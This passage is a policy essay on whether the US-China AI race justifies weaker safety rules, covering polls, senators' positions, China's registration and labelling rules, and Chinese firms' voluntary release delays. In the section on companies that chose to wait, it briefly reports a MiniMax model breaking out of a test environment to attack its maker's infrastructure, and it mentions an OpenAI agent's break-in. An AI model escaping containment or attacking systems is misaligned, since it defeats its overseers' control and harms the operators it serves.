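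The effect on the public is easier to measure. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked Americans whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development or policies that allow it. It then asked them to consider China becoming the world leader in AI and repeated the question. Support for limits fell from 66 to 50 percent, and support for rapid development rose from 19 to 33 percent. That is a large shift for one prompt, although limits still led by 17 points. The design exaggerates the shift, because people who hear the same question twice, with a threat in between, can guess that the pollster expects a different answer.

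GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019, reports a randomised experiment that compared Americans who read a short news article with others who read none. An article quoting a national security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China barely changed opinions. Another, quoting Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, cut agreement with more spending on military AI by 27 percent. A third gave a similar warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking and had little effect, so the Musk result may partly reflect who gave the warning.

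Everyone in the experiment, including the comparison group, had first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment could therefore measure what an extra message added, but not the effect of the race idea itself. It also asked about military spending and cooperation with China, not safety rules. A clean test would put one question about a safety rule to two random groups and mention China to only one of them. The New Majority poll and the GovAI experiment each did half of this.

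When polls state the trade-off openly, most respondents favor rules. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters in which most preferred stricter regulation even if the country might lose its lead. More Republicans chose regulation than opposed it. In an earlier survey by the same firm, most voters also wanted to keep the lead and to slow China's progress. Gallup found that 80 percent of Americans would keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred speed. In a 2024 poll that TIME reported, about three-quarters of Democrats and of Republicans preferred a careful approach over being first. These answers are easy to give, since respondents don't have to live with the loss of a lead. Even so, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 22 percent of Americans thought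 it not too important, or not at all important, for the United States to lead the world in AI.

Security language may not help supporters of rules much. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is a poll of 1,007 likely voters by a group that favours regulation. Compulsory safety testing before release had the support of 72 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans, while national-security testing by the government had the support of 56 percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans. The questions differed in other ways, and the margin of error for each party is wide, so the label may not explain the whole gap. But nothing in the poll suggests that officials gained public support by dropping the word "safety" from the names of the British and American institutes.

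Other research suggests that voters care more about who would pay for harm. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. Only 35 percent agreed with an unattributed quotation from David Sacks about helping "our companies win" by removing red tape, and 21 percent disagreed. The researchers also randomly assigned each person a Democratic or Republican candidate with one position on AI. Both Trump and Harris voters viewed candidates more favourably if they wanted AI companies to be liable for harm to children.

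So race language probably reduces public support for a safety rule, but probably not enough to lose it the majority. These surveys don't show how it affects legislators, who hear it far more often and from people they may need.

### How legislators reply

On the day of the Speaker's remarks, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, gave the most common reply, arguing that the United States can strengthen AI safety without losing the race (PBS News, *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety*, 2026). This is the weak form of the compatibility claim. Anyone who makes it accepts the race as the test, and so has to show that a particular rule causes little delay.

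John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, also accepts the premise of an AI race. Gioino (2026) reports in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* that Hickenlooper wants the United States to have the leading frontier models, since AI could come to "dominate the globe". He also said that the country regulates nuclear weapons, and regulates aircraft before they enter service, and should look for similar safeguards for AI. The aircraft comparison suits his purpose because it reminds listeners of an industry that stayed ahead for decades while regulators approved its products. It helps him less on the question of delay, since certifying an airliner takes years.

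Hickenlooper then suggested that perhaps "we don't need recursive learning, unlimited", meaning AI systems that improve themselves without limit. This conflicts with the main reason for racing. Brian Mast's claim that a lead keeps growing depends on AI helping to build better AI, so limiting that process would give up the advantage Mast hopes to gain. Hickenlooper may be right that the process is too dangerous to leave unlimited. But if he is, Warner's reply doesn't cover this limit, because it would slow development. Hickenlooper's suggestion matters more now than it did in September, because Democrats won control of the Senate in November and will decide which bills reach its floor from January.

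Other legislators have challenged the assumption that China will not accept any delay. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, has called for an international agreement. On 23 September 2026, the day before President Trump's planned summit with Xi Jinping, Maria Cantwell and 16 other senators wrote to ask him to negotiate AI guardrails with China. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* reproduces much of the letter, which asks for standards on development and testing, human control of autonomous systems and "technological verification" that both sides are keeping their word.

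An agreement with the rival changes the model more than any domestic argument can. If the rival accepts a delay of *e* months, the rule needs to save only *d* − *e* months of lead. In the case that failed earlier, the rule saved 0.6 months of lead but caused a one-month delay. If the rival also accepts a month's delay, the two delays cancel and the rule passes easily. It would pass even if the rival were only a little more than 40 percent likely to comply, because the expected net delay would then be less than 0.6 months.

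Winning political support for an agreement is harder than showing that both countries would benefit. In the New Majority poll, 74 percent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. The senators' request for verification addresses that distrust, but they would have to show that inspectors or technical tools could detect a breach in time. Self-interest might help. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that it could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If a disaster would destroy both countries' positions, neither loses by stopping, provided the other stops too.

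### Abiri's three assumptions

Abiri challenges the race framing and calls its central bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice", which means giving up safety oversight now to win the race and dealing with the consequences later. The bargain makes sense only if a burst of unregulated speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first adds more to national security than unregulated speed takes away.

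Abiri's best evidence is against the claim that a country can keep a lasting lead in AI. On a public ranking in which people compare chatbots' answers, the top American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024, even though American investors put $109 billion into AI that year and Chinese investors put in $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the narrowing to how quickly methods spread. Companies publish models openly, researchers change jobs, and the cost of matching an old model falls fast.

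Some of that convergence is an effect of the tests, because scores bunch together once every good model is near the maximum. Measured in months, the lead over Chinese developers has been small but persistent. In 2025 Jack Clark put it at about six months, and an opinion article in The Washington Times that argues against slowing down cites estimates of three to six months. The chip controls may now be widening the gap.

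Fast copying also weakens the assumption that a delay sets back only the home country. A developer that trains its models on the outputs of American models cannot copy one that does not yet exist. If American developers slow down by a month, such a follower slows down too, perhaps by a week or two, even without a treaty. This argument fails against a rival that does its own research, as several Chinese companies do.

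The evidence that rules barely slow developers is weaker, since much of it comes from other industries or compares one kind of regulation with another. Abiri also cites a game-theory model by Keith Chan, Gleb Papyshev and Masaru Yarime, in which strict AI regulation becomes the best policy when foreign competition is high. The model measures consumer welfare, so it supports the claim that rules make people better off, but the Speaker can't use it to judge whether they would make the country lose its edge.

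Abiri describes security risks over three periods. In the near term, unregulated AI makes disinformation and cyberattacks cheaper. Later it could help small groups build biological weapons, and in the long run developers could deploy systems that nobody controls. In each period, the country that races ahead is exposed to the same capabilities once its rivals catch up. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to abandon oversight altogether, but it is a less complete defence of any one rule, because an opponent can accept all of it and still say that the rule causes a month's delay and prevents nothing.

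### The strongest case for racing

The best argument against Abiri's view, which Abiri states fairly, is that a small lead could decide military power. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski argued in the 1960s that peace is more likely when one side is much stronger, because the stronger side need not fight and the weaker side would be foolish to. A 2018 report by the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, argued that the first country to lead in AI would gain growing advantages in intelligence, cyber operations and planning. If that is right, how long a lead lasts matters less than Abiri supposes, because a country might need to be ahead only once, at the right moment.

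Recent models make the danger of a rival's lead less speculative. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, to vetted partners working on cyber defence. A few months' head start lets defenders repair their systems before attackers have a similar model. If a hostile government had built it first, it would have had those months to attack systems that had not been repaired.

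A rule should then be judged by its effect on the chance of keeping the lead above some minimum, not by its effect on the average lead. Suppose the lead is six months and a country needs at least four to hold a decisive advantage. A rule that shortens the lead by one month leaves five, which is enough. An accident that sets the home country back twelve months and the rival six would wipe out the lead. If the rule makes such an accident 10 percentage points less likely, it raises the chance of keeping the advantage by the same amount, even though it shortens the lead on average.

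But if the lead is only four and a half months, the same rule cuts it to three and a half, and the advantage is certainly lost. An opponent would be right to reject the rule if an accident without it was unlikely. The military argument can therefore support a safety rule or defeat it, depending on figures that nobody has. Estimates of the lead range from three to six months, which is both below and above the minimum needed for an advantage in this example.

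## Whether China develops AI without safety rules

The reply that the United States is in a race with China assumes that China will not slow its own developers, and much of that assumption can be checked. Thomas Mahnken told Congress only that he suspected it. Jay Obernolte was firmer when he opened a House hearing on the Chinese company DeepSeek on 8 April 2025. According to Tech Policy Press's transcript, he said that the United States could not risk burdensome regulation "when competitors like China are racing ahead with fewer constraints". He also complained in that speech that Chinese models had safeguards against discussing Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs but not against malicious use.

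Those are different complaints, because a Chinese company might face few constraints, or it might face many that do little to prevent accidents. When Obernolte spoke, China already had more binding national rules on AI than the United States, and it has added several since.

### What a company must do before release

Chinese regulators write narrow rules for one technology at a time, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls a "small-incision" approach. The lead agency is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

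The most demanding rule, which took effect on 15 August 2023, requires a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public to pass a security assessment and register if its service could sway public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers every major chatbot. Reviewers use a standard first published in 2024. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 ordinary ones. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The standard is formally voluntary, but a company that ignores it is unlikely to get registered.

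No regulation sets a deadline for the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) to decide on an application, and lawyers who prepare applications commonly tell clients to allow several months. Baidu's ERNIE chatbot is a poor guide to the usual wait. Almost six months passed between its unveiling on 16 March 2023 and its opening to everyone on 31 August, but the rule did not yet exist for most of that time. By the end of 2024 CAC had registered 302 services, 238 of them that year, or more than four a week.

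| Binding rule | In force since | What the company must do | Wait before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of public generative AI | August 2023 | Test the model, submit the results, register | Several months, by lawyers' estimates |
| Ethics review of certain research | December 2023 | Get approval from an ethics committee, then from outside experts | About 30 days for each step |
| Labelling of generated content | September 2025 | Add visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data | None |
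| Reporting of cybersecurity incidents | November 2025 | Report serious incidents within hours | None |
| Services that imitate people | July 2026 | Pass a security assessment; protect users from dependence | No published figure |

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 and mentions AI for the first time. It promises state support for research and computing infrastructure, along with better risk monitoring, but doesn't set a test that developers must pass. Its new powers mostly concern attacks on networks. Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime to Address AI* notes that the authorities can now freeze the assets of foreigners who seriously endanger China's network security. A separate rule gives operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident and most others four hours, far less than New York's 72.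 That rule covers outages and data leaks, but would not normally cover a model that behaved dangerously in a test.

The 2023 rule also requires training data to come from lawful sources and respect intellectual property, and any personal information in it to have a legal basis, such as consent. But only the ethics review requires approval while the work is still research, and the committee that gives the first approval usually belongs to the company itself. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China* lists the systems that regulators single out, including models that can mobilise the public and highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where they could endanger people's safety or health. Companies register later, when they are ready to offer a service to the Chinese public, and they don't need to register models that they use only internally or offer only abroad.

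### Political control and accident prevention

Obernolte was right that much of the system protects the government. The 2024 standard lists 31 risks, and the first eight are kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", from inciting subversion and separatism to violence and obscenity. Nine more concern discrimination, and the rest cover commercial misconduct, personal rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers. None covers helping someone make a biological weapon, or a model evading its operators' control.

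Some rules do protect users. The July 2026 measures on services that imitate people require companies to undergo an assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and on reaching a million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones. Providers must also remind anyone who has used the service for two hours without a break, according to the University of Cologne's *Regulation of AI*. Children under 14 need a parent's consent, and nobody may offer a virtual partner to a minor. But the draft of the same measures also barred content that endangers national security or involves illegal religious activities, according to Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). Because one regulation covers both censorship and child protection, the number of Chinese rules is a poor measure of safety.

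### Advanced models

China has plenty of guidance on AI, but no binding rule that makes a developer test an advanced model for catastrophic risks before training or releasing it. Its main cybersecurity standards committee published a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026, extending it to AI agents and open-source models. Mills (2026) writes in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the framework "mandates" controls, but companies have no legal duty to follow it. The second version, from 2025, already recommended that developers be able to return to an earlier version of a model and that operators keep logs.

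China is preparing more standards. The same committee published a 90-page report on AI agents that maps 11 threats and proposes eight standards, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. In July 2026 the authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models.

Official speeches have gone further than the rules. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month, President Xi Jinping spoke publicly of AI "loss of control", apparently for the first time. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum*, published at Stanford, doubted that he meant the term as Western safety researchers do. A major state-affiliated think tank had earlier accepted that such risks exist but ranked them a medium-to-low priority because they seemed unlikely in the near term.

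A general AI law might turn some of this guidance into legal duties. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans but dropped it from the 2025 plan. The state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said on 31 July 2026 that it would speed up work on the law, and repeated the promise on 3 November. It has published neither a text nor a timetable. *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, notes that the country still has no unified AI law.

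The commission's other duties include promoting the AI industry. At the same July briefing, it celebrated growth of more than 30 percent in AI industries and an estimate that the national computing network would attract 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment by 2030, according to Now Finance's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. The commission is therefore promoting an industry while preparing the law to restrain it. Congress ended a similar arrangement for nuclear power in 1974. On 26 November another agency, the National Data Administration, published draft rules with twelve measures to help AI development, including clearer terms for using data in training.

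### What the rules cost and how strictly officials enforce them

Enforcement became stricter in 2026, mainly over labels. CAC sanctioned the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI for labelling violations, Mills reports. In April, officials in Tianjin punished platforms for the same offence, and CAC began a four-month national campaign against abuses of AI, according to China AI News Digest (2026). Anyone using an app can see that a label is missing, but not whether the app's maker tested the model for dangerous skills.

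Officials also tend to correct companies before they punish them. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* describes special enforcement actions in Shanghai that aimed to guide generative-AI companies into compliance. The Supreme People's Court took a similar approach to lawsuits in a recent opinion, under which the provider of a software-based system is liable for harm only if the provider was at fault. However, Yablonskaya (2026) adds in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that the court, in its commentary, expects more care from developers as systems become more autonomous.

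There is little evidence of what safety rules cost Chinese companies. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by an association of privacy professionals, reports that some major platforms suspended their role-play characters while they reviewed the new requirements for human-like services. Those platforms lost business because of a rule meant to prevent harm. But regulators had softened several requirements between the draft and the final text, so companies evidently had some influence. There is no Chinese counterpart to the GDPR studies. The closest evidence is that Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders while registering every public chatbot. They might have been closer without the registration rule, but they have also had far fewer chips, so registration is probably not their main obstacle.

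### How Chinese models do in safety tests

A model can satisfy the Chinese system and still fail an American test. DeepSeek served the Chinese public under the registration rule, yet its most secure model complied with almost every malicious request in the American government's 2025 test. Obernolte's evidence on biological weapons, that DeepSeek blocked dangerous information less effectively than any other model tested, came from a competitor. (The transcript credits a "philanthropic" evaluation, evidently a mishearing of "Anthropic".)

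Chinese testers have found similar weaknesses. The state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control so low also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Concordia, which monitors models from several countries, found in early 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold. A Chinese legislator could fairly say that this trend is not unique to China.

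Open release makes poor safeguards matter more. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai (Zhipu) announced GLM-5.3, a model nearly as good at hacking as American ones, and acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified the weights once they were public. Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used an earlier GLM model to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agent, because guardrails had made American models decline to help.

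### Companies that chose to wait

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk. Other companies then took precautions too. MiniMax found that its M4 model could break out of a test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure. According to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version and offered them separately to a few domestic research institutions. Ma writes for the state-run Global Times, which has an interest in showing Chinese companies as responsible, but the companies' announcements are specific.

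DeepSeek went furthest on 3 December, when it published a policy on four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains how it works. The company compares each new model with others in every risk area. A model weaker than the best existing open model is at level 1, and DeepSeek may release it after ordinary safety checks. A model that matches or beats the best open model is at level 2, and one that matches the best models of any kind is at level 3. DeepSeek may release the weights of a level 2 or 3 model only with the approval of an internal committee of at least seven people, the minimum size in China's ethics-review rules. Testers must examine the model without the filters that protect DeepSeek's own website, because people who download the weights don't get those filters.

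One weakness is that the levels depend on what competitors have already released. Suppose a DeepSeek model scores 60 on a test of hacking skill when the best open model scores 55. It needs the committee's approval. If another company then publishes a model that scores 65, DeepSeek's model falls to level 1, though it is as dangerous as before. The policy is also DeepSeek's own, so the company can change it when a rival pulls ahead.

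*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, an essay on what Beijing could do, makes the harsher claim that every Chinese frontier company has worse safety and transparency practices than even Elon Musk's xAI. It argues that American leaders would take China's talk of safety seriously only if China passed a binding law at least as strong as California's SB 53. DeepSeek's policy addresses part of the complaint about transparency but not the demand for a law.

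### What Kyle Chan told Congress

Obernolte and Mahnken both described China as a rival in the same race as the United States. By contrast, Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told the House committee on China on 16 April 2026 that Beijing's policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, Chan, 2026). He says they want AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about general intelligence, so his claim is about the government and the industry as a whole.

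If Chan is right, Beijing has its own reasons to regulate AI services, because hospitals need systems that work and a government that fears unrest needs systems that avoid politics. It has less reason to either restrict or speed up research on the most powerful models. This is an inference from Chan's testimony, which was mainly about industrial policy. Beijing's incentives could also change quickly if Chinese leaders came to think that the first country to build such models would gain a decisive advantage.

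### How large the American lead is

Chan put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, calculated that the gap had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14. Both estimates are close to the six months Jack Clark gave for DeepSeek in 2025, so the US lead has not vanished or grown much.

The American lead in AI varies by skill. On a coding test that Z.ai designed, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 completed 34.5 percent of tasks, compared with 29.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 39.5 percent for Claude Fable 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Fable 5 had been available by June, two months earlier. On general knowledge, GLM-5.3 trailed older American models. But Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reported Z.ai's claim that the model had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one important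 cybersecurity benchmark. Anyone who argues that the American lead protects the country from cyberattacks is relying on the area where that lead seems smallest.

American companies are spending more than China on AI infrastructure. Chan reports that four of them plan to spend $650 billion this year, mostly on data centres. The 4 trillion yuan expected for China's computing network, roughly $560 billion, is spread over five years. But Chinese models are more widely adopted by one measure, having overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face. All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released.

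### Which form of the premise holds

China has safety rules for AI, and its developers sometimes wait. But no Chinese law requires a company to stop training an advanced model, or to keep its weights private, on the grounds that people might misuse it or that it might cause harm on its own.

However, an American rule does not pass the race test just because China has rules too. China's registration rule dates from 2023, so the present gap of several months already reflects any delay it causes Chinese developers. A new American delay of one month would still shorten the lead by a month unless Chinese companies waited longer than they do now. In the earlier example, a rule that delayed American developers by a month and saved 0.6 months of lead would pass if the rival added a delay of 0.4 months, about twelve days.

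New delays of that length are plausible. Z.ai's and MiniMax's restrictions are recent, and DeepSeek's committee has just begun work. But these measures are voluntary, and the companies can quickly reverse them. American companies are making similar choices. Liu reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. Even so, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in early December that the American industry should not pause unless China did too. A binding Chinese delay for advanced models would have to come from the promised AI law, or from an agreement like the one that 17 senators urged on President Trump.
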